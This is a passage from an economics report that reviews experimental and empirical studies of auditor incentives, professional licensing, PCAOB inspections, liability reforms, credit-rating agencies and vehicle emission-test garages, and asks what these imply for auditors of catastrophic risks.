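- Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how other buyers had fared.
- Under competition, buyers could choose among four sellers after comparing their prices.

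The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough for buyers and sellers to achieve all possible gains from trade. The table gives the results for the most informative combinations. Its last column shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to buyers with a serious problem.

| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Serious problems undertreated |
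|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Reputation, competition and verifiability | 93% | 46% | 36% |

Liability was by far the most effective single safeguard. Buyers paid an average of 7.8 points for treatment, compared with 7.1 without any safeguard, but they were much better off. Verifiability alone had almost no benefit. In theory, sellers should have set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment. They rarely did, but that does not fully explain the failure, because even at such prices they often gave the thorough treatment to buyers who did not need it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that some sellers also cared how their own earnings compared with the buyer's. If verifiability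 works no better for auditors, letting them bill only for tests they have run would not stop them from running too few.

However, liability in this experiment was a rule that sellers could not break. Real liability is a chance of having to pay damages later, which an auditor with little money may ignore. The experiment shows how much buyers gain when undertreatment is impossible, but not how large a penalty or how high a detection probability would be needed to deter it.

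Reputation encouraged more people to trade, but sellers treated them no better. Buyers learned from bad experiences. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, buyers traded in the next round 57 per cent of the time after adequate treatment and 32 per cent of the time after undertreatment. But a buyer with a minor problem could not tell a careful seller from one who always gave the cheap treatment, so carelessness went unnoticed about half the time. Everyone also knew when the game would end, which in theory removes the value of a good reputation. Auditors who expect to stay in business have more reason to protect their reputations.

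Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found much larger effects of reputation in similar experiments where buyers always discovered poor quality afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this difference in detection may explain why reputation had less effect in their own experiment. They also mention that buyers in their experiment knew only their own history with a seller. That may matter less, since Huck and colleagues got the same results whether or not buyers could see how a seller had treated others.

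Competition reduced prices by about 2 points and increased trade, but it did not make sellers more careful. The market where sellers competed without any other safeguard had the highest rate of undertreatment in the table. This fits the concern that auditors who compete on price will put in less effort, although the difference from the market with no safeguards could be due to chance.

Money was not the only motive, since 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in every round even without any safeguard. Some auditors would presumably also do careful work under the worst incentives, so the simple condition overstates the problem in a profession with many such people.

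The laboratory sellers were told each buyer's problem without having to investigate, so cheating meant choosing the wrong treatment for a known problem. An auditor has to work to find out whether there is a problem at all, and the experiment did not let sellers choose whether to do that work.

### Letting investors choose the auditor

Other laboratory studies test the conflict of interest that arises when a company's managers choose its auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could directly measure how often auditors compromised their independence, which outsiders can rarely do in real companies. Auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them.

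This supports the idea that *S* affects how auditors behave, even when their skills are unchanged. But investors lose money when they rely on a false report, so they have a reason to hire an honest auditor. The neighbours of a chemical plant are rarely organised well enough to hire anyone, and a regulator acting for them does not bear the loss itself.

Changing who hires auditors can affect both their financial dependence and their sense of duty. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, designed experimental markets to separate the two. They varied whether a manager or an independent third party hired the auditor, and whether the auditor was explicitly working on the investors' behalf. A regulator that assigns auditors removes their financial dependence on the audited firm, but would have to do more to make them feel a duty to the people who use their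 reports.

Formal hiring rules may not determine who chooses the auditor in practice. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave the job of hiring a company's auditor to the board's audit committee, but *Auditor Hiring Control*, a working paper on experienced auditors and the people who prepare company accounts, cites evidence that managers remain involved. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, gives managers less opportunity to influence the choice.

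### Randomly enforced minimum standards in Kenya

No known experiment has randomly required some auditors but not others to hold a licence. In the closest study, *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) worked with the Kenyan government to test minimum patient safety standards at all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. They divided the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly selected some for a new system of regular inspections. Inspectors scored each facility on a checklist, gave low scorers a deadline to improve and could recommend closing facilities that were unlicensed or had very low scores.

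Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the average facility in the selected markets scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on the checklist than the average facility elsewhere. About 87 per cent of the improvement came from existing facilities getting better, and about 5 per cent from poor ones closing. People did not use health facilities less, and prices did not rise for the average patient, contrary to the usual worry about stricter standards.

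Removing unlicensed facilities was harder. Private facilities without a licence were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close in the selected markets, but new ones replaced them or the old ones reopened, often still without a licence. Unlicensed facilities as a group treated about as many patients as before.

Bedoya and colleagues also tested for the information problem at the centre of Carl Shapiro's licensing model. In some markets they showed patients each facility's grade, from A to D. If patients' ignorance had been holding quality down, those facilities should have improved more, but they did not. Many facilities also spent far more than the rules required, possibly because they overestimated the risk of closure. If so, that would suggest that the threat of closure can work even if the regulator seldom carries it out.

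This is only weak evidence against Shapiro's model. Patients can already see some of what the checklist covers, such as whether a nurse uses a new needle, while his model concerns quality they cannot see. The largest gains were in inputs such as buildings, equipment and supplies, and the study did not measure whether patients' health improved. A similar study of auditors would show that inspected firms had better laboratories, but not how carefully they used them.

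### Back-checking a search for rare faults

The Gujarat reform is encouraging for audits that consist of measurements. A second person can sample the same chimney ten days later, and the two sets of readings should agree on average even though pollution varies from day to day. Audits for rare and severe faults are harder to check because a clean report is usually correct even when the auditor was careless.

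In Gujarat, about 29 per cent of readings under the old rules were false, and each plant supplied about seven readings, so one visit by a back-checker had a good chance of exposing a dishonest auditor. When faults are as rare as in the earlier example, a bond of about $28.5m is enough only if a second auditor repeats every audit. If the second auditor repeats only one in five, as in Gujarat, the bond has to be about $143m. None of the experiments tested such a bond, or any other large sum that an auditor would forfeit for careless work.

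Comparing raw test results, as the colleges did, would expose invented work more often. But Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure by standard methods, so an auditor who completed the list honestly had done the job. An auditor who spent three days on the standard tests and reported the results truthfully would pass a back-check of those tests, and one who spent three weeks looking for something unusual would get no credit in the back-check for the extra effort.

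Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract that Rahman proposed in 2012, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution levels vary enough naturally to show whether an auditor has measured them. Where faults are rare, the authority would have to plant them, and none of these experiments tested whether auditors could tell a planted fault from a real one.

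## Studies of what stricter entry rules do to quality, price and supply

The Gujarat reform changed auditors' incentives but not their entry requirements. Governments more often raise the entry requirements for an occupation and change little else. Economists have studied such rules mostly by comparing American states, which set their own requirements for most occupations. They generally find fewer practitioners and higher prices where requirements are stricter. The evidence on quality is harder to interpret, partly because every study measures it differently.

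### Fewer entrants and higher prices

The closest evidence comes from an education rule for certified public accountants (CPAs), the only people who may audit American public companies. States used to require 120 semester hours of college coursework, which usually takes four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in the 1980s, and every other state eventually did the same. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compared universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that had not yet done so. The rule reduced the number of people taking the CPA examination for the first time by about 15 per cent. Some of this fall may be due to candidates rushing to take the examination before the rule came into force, since numbers rose by 21 per cent in the preceding year. But numbers were still lower three years after the change.

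Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others after the extra year of study became mandatory. Their analysis of parental income and financial aid suggests that this was partly because the extra year was harder for some people to afford.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studies many occupations using survey data on more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018. It relies on seemingly arbitrary differences in which occupations states license, such as Minnesota licensing dental assistants while neighbouring Wisconsin does not. Licensing an occupation raised hourly wages by about 15 per cent and reduced employment by about 29 per cent.

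Prices also tend to rise. Pagliero cites a study in which stricter rules for nurses raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent.

Svorny defends restricted entry on the grounds that higher pay gives practitioners more to lose. But a 15 per cent increase is small compared with the markup in the simple model, where the fee had to be 35 per cent above cost for a one-in-five chance of losing the licence to keep an auditor diligent.

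### Inferring quality from what customers will pay

Kleiner and Soltas infer quality from how much work customers buy after the price rises, because they have no direct measure of it. Suppose a state starts to license opticians and the price of fitting glasses goes up. If customers think opticians are no better than before, they will buy less, and earlier research suggests roughly how much less. If they cut back by less than that, Kleiner and Soltas conclude that customers now value the service more.

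The main estimate assumes that a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by 3 per cent, so a 15 per cent rise would reduce the hours of work sold by about 45 per cent. Total hours actually fell by only about 26 per cent, with 29 per cent fewer workers each working about 3 per cent longer. Customers must therefore have seen some improvement, which in the model offsets about 80 per cent of the price increase.

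Higher wages repay workers only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces an occupation's surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from trading its services, by 12 per cent. Workers bear about 70 per cent of the loss and customers bear the rest, although the customers' share is small enough that it could be due to chance.

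The estimated loss depends on how strongly purchases are assumed to respond to prices, a figure taken from other research. The loss is 22 per cent, though very imprecisely estimated, if a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by 1.5 per cent, and just under 10 per cent if it reduces them by 6 per cent. More fundamentally, states with and without a licence may differ in ways that affect employment. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, while the rise in wages hardly changed.

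The 12 per cent figure applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. Within this group, customers seem to value licensing more in the occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from this trend, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a licence adds nothing to willingness to pay in occupations that no state licenses, but about 50 per cent in those that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. A benefit that large would probably make licensing worthwhile. However, their main sample excludes universally licensed occupations because there is no unlicensed state to compare them with.

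### Customer ratings and licence badges

Customers can reward licensed practitioners only if they pay attention to licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using an American website where people request quotes for home repairs and improvements. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the website verified it, typically within six days, and then added a badge to their profile. The researchers compared the same professionals' chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge did not significantly change those chances, whereas a professional's first customer review clearly raised them.

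Even at face value, the estimated value of the badge was small, equivalent to a price cut of about $3 on a $200 job. In a separate national survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for such work, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned licensing among their three main reasons for choosing that person. Some may have assumed that everyone had a licence. The published version of the study (Farronato and colleagues, 2024) also reports some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

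A licensing law could improve every provider's work even if customers don't notice the badge. Farronato and colleagues therefore also compared states with stricter and looser rules, covering 18 occupations. They scored each rule on its fees, examinations, experience requirements and similar features. Pest controllers in Oregon must be 18, pay $206 and pass two examinations, which is about average strictness. Plumbers in Rhode Island must be 22, pay $737, pass two examinations and have five years' experience, which is about one standard deviation stricter.

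An increase of that size raised the prices customers paid by 3.2 per cent and reduced the number of quotes per job by about 2 per cent. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again. The researchers could adjust for details of each job, but jobs in strict states may still have differed in ways the data did not record. They also warn that ratings miss harm to other people and dangers customers cannot see, and that rare but costly mistakes might not show up even in a sample this large.

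Customer ratings would be an even worse measure of audits. The customer is usually the audited firm, which might give a high rating to an auditor who finished quickly and found nothing. Farronato and colleagues mention Shapiro's view that good feedback from customers can replace licensing, but that works only if those customers want careful work.

### An extra year of study for accountants

Supporters of the 150-hour rule said that it would attract better candidates and improve audits. Barrios found that the number of candidates who passed all four parts of the examination at one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, so the rule seems to have deterred strong and weak candidates about equally.

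Pass rates alone would have made the rule look better. Before adjusting for other differences, 16 per cent of candidates passed everything without the rule and 17 per cent with it, but the average number passing at each university fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting. The pass rate rose because an even larger share of the weak candidates had gone, and most of them would have failed to get a licence at that sitting anyway.

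Barrios collected the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states and compared those who had entered under the stricter rule with others of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those under the stricter rule were promoted no faster, took just as long to become partners in audit firms, stayed with their employers for about the same time and were no less likely to leave public accounting. Their written job descriptions, which Barrios used as a rough test of writing skill, were slightly shorter and no different in complexity.

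These measures are indirect, and people choose what to put on a résumé. Barrios did find that accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, which suggests that the data can reveal differences in ability. But promotion depends partly on how people compare with their colleagues, so if a whole intake improved, its members might not be promoted any faster. Employers and report users may also want different things from an auditor, and an audit firm that competes on price could promote the one who finishes in three days.

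Some results in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* changed between versions. An earlier draft reported that accountants under the rule left public accounting faster and earned more. The 2021 version finds similar rates of leaving and reports that wage data were unavailable. Both versions found no effect on promotion.

Barrios chose not to use audit quality as the main measure, because it also depends on clients' managers, the audit firm and the threat of lawsuits. Misconduct is a closer measure of diligence than promotion is. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*, which summarises the research on the rule, reports that the extra education did not reduce misconduct by CPAs. But misconduct data would not include careless audits that nobody detects.

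The rule is also a poor test of specialised training because most states did not increase the required hours in accounting or business. Candidates could make up the total with a second major or with courses that led to no degree, and such courses probably did not make it much easier to examine a company's accounts.

Chicago Booth describes a March 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, which found that accountants facing more specialised requirements, with more accounting courses, were much less likely to move to jobs outside accounting and earned less. In the simple model, the effect on diligence is unclear, because having fewer alternatives should make accountants more afraid of losing their licence, while lower pay gives them less to lose.

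Chicago Booth reports that at least half of states have now created alternatives to the 150-hour rule that require less education and more work experience. If the states made this change at different times, researchers could repeat Barrios's comparison in reverse. They could learn more than he did if they also had inspectors' findings on individual audits, because auditors may learn very different habits from two extra semesters in a classroom than from a year of supervised audits.

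### Fewer deaths after midwives needed licences

The strongest evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from midwifery. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2016) studied laws requiring midwives to hold a licence, which American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. Because the laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare maternal deaths in places that had just introduced licensing with deaths in places that had not. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 6 to 7 per cent.

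The main reason for doubt is that places that licensed midwives may have been improving public health in other ways at the same time. Still, deaths are a much better measure than customer ratings or promotions, because they do not depend on whether the patient could judge the midwife's work and they are the harm the law was meant to prevent.

Farronato and colleagues, however, list earlier studies of electricians, building contractors, dentists and doctors in which stricter rules did not improve quality, or even made it worse. They describe positive findings as rare and give teaching as one example, where the gains went mainly to high-income areas. Midwifery laws may have done more for quality because many midwives were untrained before the laws, so even a modest standard could remove dangerous mistakes. Accountants already had four years of college and had to pass an examination before a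 fifth year was required, so there was much less room for improvement.

### Competence, effort and the cost of careful work

None of these studies distinguishes practitioners who could not do good work from those who did not try. The table shows what each measure could reveal.

| Study | Measure of quality | Would it reveal poor skills? | Would it reveal low effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrios, examinations | Candidates passing or failing all four parts | Yes, at entry | No |
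| Barrios, careers | Promotion, time with an employer, time in public accounting | If employers notice | If employers notice and object |
| Kleiner and Soltas | Customers' willingness to pay | If customers notice | If customers notice |
| Farronato and colleagues | Five-star ratings and repeat use | If customers notice | If customers notice |
| Anderson, Brown and colleagues | Maternal deaths | Yes, when they cause deaths | Yes, when it causes deaths |

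Some evidence supports Carl Shapiro's assumption that licensing makes people train more than they otherwise would. Klee's results were mixed, but Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing an occupation adds about 0.4 years to workers' average schooling and delays young people's entry by about 1.1 years. It also shifts people from general degrees towards vocational and graduate ones.

No study here tests his condition that training makes careful work cheaper relative to careless work, because none measures what either kind of work costs the practitioner. Barrios cites a 1999 theoretical paper by Lee and colleagues in which education and effort together determine audit quality, but any effect of education on the cost of effort in such a model has to be assumed. In that model, the 150-hour rule raises audit fees, which benefits accountants who already have a licence and harms their clients.

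Researchers could test Shapiro's condition directly by training a randomly chosen half of a group of licensed auditors and timing their work. The condition would hold if training shortened diligent audits by more days than careless ones. They would also need planted faults or back-checks to confirm that the diligent audits were still as thorough as before.

### Average occupations and auditors of catastrophic risks

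Licensing people who audit for rare disasters could still be worthwhile despite the average loss of 12 per cent. That average combines occupations in which licensing has very different effects, and Kleiner and Soltas warned in an earlier version of the study (2019) that the data were too weak to judge any single one. They also assume that customers receive all the benefits of good work. They calculate that benefits to other people would have to be worth at least 8.6 per cent of the price for each year of required training to reverse their conclusion, and consider this implausible for most of the occupations they studied.

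It is quite plausible for an auditor of catastrophic risks. On a $1.0m audit, 8.6 per cent is $86,000, while in the earlier example of a possible $1bn disaster, diligence was worth $2.3m more than it cost. A one-year training rule would therefore pass this rough test if it made auditors only 4 percentage points more likely to be diligent. The studies of opticians, plumbers and accountants cannot show whether training would achieve even that.

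Willingness to pay could also overstate how much a stricter entry rule improves audits. If a law requires firms to buy audits, they have to keep buying them when the rule raises the price. An economist who expected them to cut back as ordinary customers do would conclude that audits had improved, even if auditors were doing the same three days of tests for a higher fee.

The midwifery results don't show that a licence would work for these auditors either. A midwife is present at the birth and everyone soon knows if the mother dies, whereas an auditor who misses a dangerous fault may never hear of it. Births were also common, and dangerous enough at the time for a 6 or 7 per cent fall in deaths to be visible in the statistics. Teaching midwives safer methods could save lives even if they worked no harder, but an auditor who knows how to find a fault still has to spend the three weeks looking.

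Counting disasters would be an impractical way to test whether a licence makes auditors more diligent. In the same example, the chance of disaster within a year is 0.35 per cent after a careless audit and 0.05 per cent after a diligent one. If a licence made every careless auditor diligent, researchers would need roughly 3,500 audits with the licence and 3,500 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They could expect about 14 disasters among those audits, each costing $1bn. If the licence changed only half of the careless auditors, they would need about 19,000 audits in each group. Inspectors can instead re-examine finished audits for skipped work, without waiting for a disaster.

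## Studies and cases of inspection, liability and competition among licensed verifiers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal, has inspected finished company audits since 2003. It selects some of each firm's audits, reads the files and lists the checks that the auditors skipped or did badly. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing companies whose shares trade in the United States. The accountants already had licences, so inspections raised the detection probability *q* without changing the entry test.

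Governments have also changed how much licensed auditors can lose in court, and some licensed trades face far more competition than others. Economists have compared auditors before and after such changes, or in places with and without them. Unlike the conditions in the Gujarat study, these were not assigned at random, so each comparison may reflect something else that changed at the same time.

### Small audit firms that left when inspections began

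The American audit profession had regulated itself for more than fifty years before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was created. The board now inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years if it is smaller.

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, many before they were inspected. They were worse auditors than those who stayed. They were more likely to have avoided the profession's peer reviews or broken the PCAOB's rules, and reviewers who did examine their work reported more serious problems. Their former clients' new auditors were also more likely than they had been to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the coming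 year.

DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audits by giving weak auditors a reason to leave. If so, inspections screened them out, as people usually expect an entry examination to do, even though the accountants at these firms had already passed one. But the result does not show that any auditor who stayed worked harder.

The timing also allows other explanations. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, dates the departures to 2002–2004, so some firms may have left before inspections started in 2003. They may have expected to fail them, but they may also have left because of the new law's other costs, which would have been hardest for struggling firms to bear.

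### More warnings without more work

Going-concern opinions are a popular measure of audit quality because anyone can read them. But an auditor can issue more of them without doing more work. Suppose 1,000 companies are in financial trouble and 50 of them will fail within a year. The table shows three imaginary auditors.

| Auditor | Companies warned | Failures that followed a warning | False warnings |
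|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80 | 30 of 50 | 50 |
| Careless, but afraid of blame | 180 | 38 of 50 | 142 |
| Diligent | 80 | 38 of 50 | 42 |

A researcher who looks only at companies that failed would rate a frightened auditor and a diligent one as equally good, because the two differ only in how often they give false warnings about companies that survive.

Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* checked a number of measures against the PCAOB's findings on individual audits. Several predicted deficient work as expected but, unexpectedly, inspectors found more deficiencies in audits that ended with a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may fail. Aobdia suggests that the warning works as a disclaimer, so the auditor has less to fear if the rest of the audit is poor.

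This weakens DeFond and Lennox's finding about the new auditors, who may just have been cautious with clients they did not know. DeFond and Lennox's other evidence, from peer reviews and inspection reports, does not depend on going-concern opinions.

### Foreign auditors whose governments keep inspectors out

All auditors of American public companies became subject to inspection at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of inspections from everything else in the 2002 law. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, avoided this problem by studying foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments do not allow it. Two auditors can therefore work under the same American rules while only one expects to be inspected.

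Before the inspection programme began, the two groups showed no observable difference. Afterwards, auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's financial controls. Their clients also did less earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to flatter profits. These results fit greater diligence better than caution alone, because finding a flaw in a client's controls takes more work than adding a warning to the report. Some of the pattern might still come from auditors who were frightened but worked no harder.

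Governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, and those that refused may have differed in other ways that began to matter later. This is less likely because the two groups were similar beforehand. The difference also appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so it does not seem to depend on the lack of a local inspector.

Lamoreaux measured the effect of being open to inspection, and actual inspections seem to improve audits further. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain.

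The PCAOB is concerned with companies listed in the United States, so fear of being caught on these audits probably doesn't explain the improvement. More likely, the firms changed their methods or training for all clients. If so, inspection may work partly as Carl Shapiro hoped compulsory training would, except that firms learn from mistakes in their own files.

### How often inspectors come and what they find

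*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares clients of small and midsize audit firms and reports significantly higher audit quality, and higher fees, when the auditor is inspected every year rather than every three years. An auditor's number of clients determines how often it is inspected, so the auditors inspected yearly are also larger and, by DeAngelo's argument about collateral, would be expected to do better work even without yearly inspections.

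Inspection reports seem to separate good small firms from bad ones fairly well. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that among auditors inspected every three years, clients of those whose reports listed serious deficiencies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The evidence conflicts for auditors inspected yearly, which include all the largest firms, and their reports do not appear to distinguish better auditors from worse ones.

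*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a later paper by DeFond and Lennox, finds that auditors issue more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls after inspectors report more deficiencies in their audits of those controls. The paper notes that fixing the deficiencies tends to raise fees and produce more bad news for clients, both of which make the auditor's dismissal more likely. It also cites earlier research that found little evidence of American companies leaving an auditor because of a bad inspection report. The reports apparently change auditors' behaviour without much pressure from customers, which is encouraging for audits whose customers want only a clean result.

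After two decades of inspections, the PCAOB still finds many deficient audits. It reported that in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had signed without enough evidence to support the opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The board picks many audits that look risky, so these rates overstate how common bad audits are, and changes in the mix of audits can move them from year to year. The rates are better evidence that inspectors can detect poor work in a finished file than that inspection has fixed it.

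In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the final law left that provision out. An auditor deciding how much effort to put into a five-year relationship with a client has to guess whether inspections will continue until it ends.

### Partners who protected their houses

Auditors in an ordinary British partnership could once lose their savings and homes if the firm could not pay a damages claim. The limited liability partnership, introduced later, protects those assets. It therefore reduces *B*, the amount an auditor can forfeit, without changing the licence or the entry rules.

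Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, found that large firms and firms with more exposure to lawsuits were more likely to adopt limited liability. This fits Dye's prediction that the auditors with the most to protect would seek it first. Lennox and Li found no evidence of the expected decline in audit quality, or that the firms lost market share or had to charge less. The firms' clientele did shift towards riskier companies with publicly traded shares.

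Partners still had much to lose, which may partly explain the missing effect. The firm's assets remained exposed, and according to Accountancy Age's *The value of limited protection*, a member who is personally negligent may owe damages to a client. The protection mattered most for very large claims caused by someone else in the firm.

Enormous claims are rare, which limits their effect on day-to-day effort. Suppose a firm has $300m and its partners own another $100m. If one careless audit in 2,000 leads to a claim large enough to take everything, shielding the partners' $100m from claims lowers the expected cost of carelessness by $50,000. In the earlier example, a careless auditor saved $700,000. The effect of such a small change would be hard to detect even if partners responded exactly as the theory predicts.

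Riskier clients deserve more attention than they usually get, because an auditor with less to lose may accept jobs it would once have refused, even if it keeps up its standards on each one. The public may gain, since risky companies need auditors too, or it may lose if the harder audits need extra work that they don't get.

### Fewer warnings after 1995

American lawmakers made a broader change with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Before it, an auditor who was only slightly to blame for investors' losses could have to pay nearly all of them. ICAEW, a professional body for British accountants, illustrates this kind of rule with an example in which a court holds an employee 80 per cent responsible for a fraud, a software supplier 10 per cent and the auditor 10 per cent. The employee has no money and the supplier has closed, so the auditor pays everything. Under the 1995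 Act, defendants who had not knowingly broken the law generally had to pay only their own share. The Act also made weak lawsuits easier to dismiss.

This affected ordinary-sized claims as well as catastrophic ones. Suppose one careless audit in 50 leads to a $20m claim, which adds $400,000 to the expected cost of carelessness. A rule that cuts the auditor's share of the claim to a quarter lowers that expected cost by $300,000, six times the effect of limited liability in the example above.

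*Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that auditors of companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have issued a going-concern warning after the Reform Act than before it.

The drop in warnings could mean that auditors became careless as the threat of lawsuits weakened. But the study looked at companies that failed, so it has the problem shown in the table of three auditors. If auditors in the early 1990s issued warnings out of fear, they would have issued fewer once the fear subsided, including to companies that later failed, even if they worked just as hard. The American economy also grew strongly in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors more optimistic about troubled clients.

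### Rating agencies after Dodd-Frank

By contrast, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, made it easier for investors to sue credit-rating agencies over inaccurate ratings and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power to penalise them. If greater liability makes agencies more diligent, their ratings should have become more accurate.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence of this in corporate bond ratings. Their data run from 2006 to 2012, according to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015). After the act, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative. In the table's terms, they moved towards the careless auditor who fears blame.

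Investors who lose money on a bond with too high a rating have a reason to sue the rating agency, while a company with too low a rating pays more interest but rarely has a case. The agency therefore has the same reason to be defensive as an auditor who is liable only for missed faults.

Dimitrov and colleagues explain the result by the agencies' concern for their reputations. In a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris, an adviser who fears looking biased avoids giving favourable advice even when it is true. Dimitrov and colleagues found the effect was stronger in industries where the agency Fitch had a small market share, and where Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) therefore had more reputation to protect. An auditor with a valuable reputation may thus avoid favourable reports, even true ones, when the penalty for them goes up.

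Comparing ratings before and after Dodd-Frank needs some caution because the comparison spans the worst financial crisis in decades. The agencies had just been badly embarrassed over mortgage investments and might have toughened their ratings without any new law. *The Game Changer* (2021) reports that companies also changed their behaviour after Dodd-Frank. Those near the line between investment-grade and riskier bonds were less likely to buy a third rating to get them over it.

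Defensive ratings seem to have reduced borrowing and investment by low-rated companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared these companies with similar unrated ones and found that the rated companies cut both after the Act.

### Why the liability studies disagree

The three changes in liability differ in size and direction, so there was little reason to expect studies of them to agree. British partners gave up a form of liability that would seldom have cost them anything. The American reform of 1995 reduced the cost of everyday lawsuits. Dodd-Frank increased the penalty for one kind of mistake and left almost no penalty for the opposite kind.

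The studies also measure different things. Strong liability looks good when a study counts only missed bankruptcies, because cautious verifiers miss fewer of them, but it looks bad in Dimitrov and colleagues' study, which also counts false warnings. Lennox and Li did not find an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

These findings are consistent with each other if lawsuits mostly affect what auditors are willing to sign, and affect their effort much less. Courts see cases in which a clean report was followed by a disaster, but rarely see false alarms or careless work that did no harm. A bond that depends on back-checks would avoid this bias if the examiner also counted false alarms.

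### Garages that pass cars to keep customers

Many US states require drivers to have their cars' exhaust emissions tested, often at a private garage licensed by the state. The garage is the auditor, the driver pays for the audit, and everyone who breathes the air relies on the result. Most garages also do repairs, and a driver whose car has passed is likely to come back.

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, used records of individual tests in California and found that drivers were generally able to give inspectors a reason to help their cars pass. In an earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. An independent garage that failed one more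 car a month would lose 5.6 inspections a month in the long run, while service stations and new-car dealers would lose fewer.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied whether competition makes garages more lenient. Their data covered all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete on leniency but not on price. The fee was small compared with the more than $2,000 of service and repairs a typical car might need each year, roughly half of which was gross profit.

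Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, depending on whether the comparison adjusted for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. About 93 per cent of cars passed, so each additional rival turned roughly one in a hundred failures into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

The most convincing evidence that competition makes garages more lenient comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer shortly before the test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has finished its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 are allowed two unfinished checks and newer cars only one, so the trick is much easier on the older ones. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points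 and had practically no effect on newer ones. If pass rates were higher only because garages cluster where people own better cars, newer cars would probably pass more often too.

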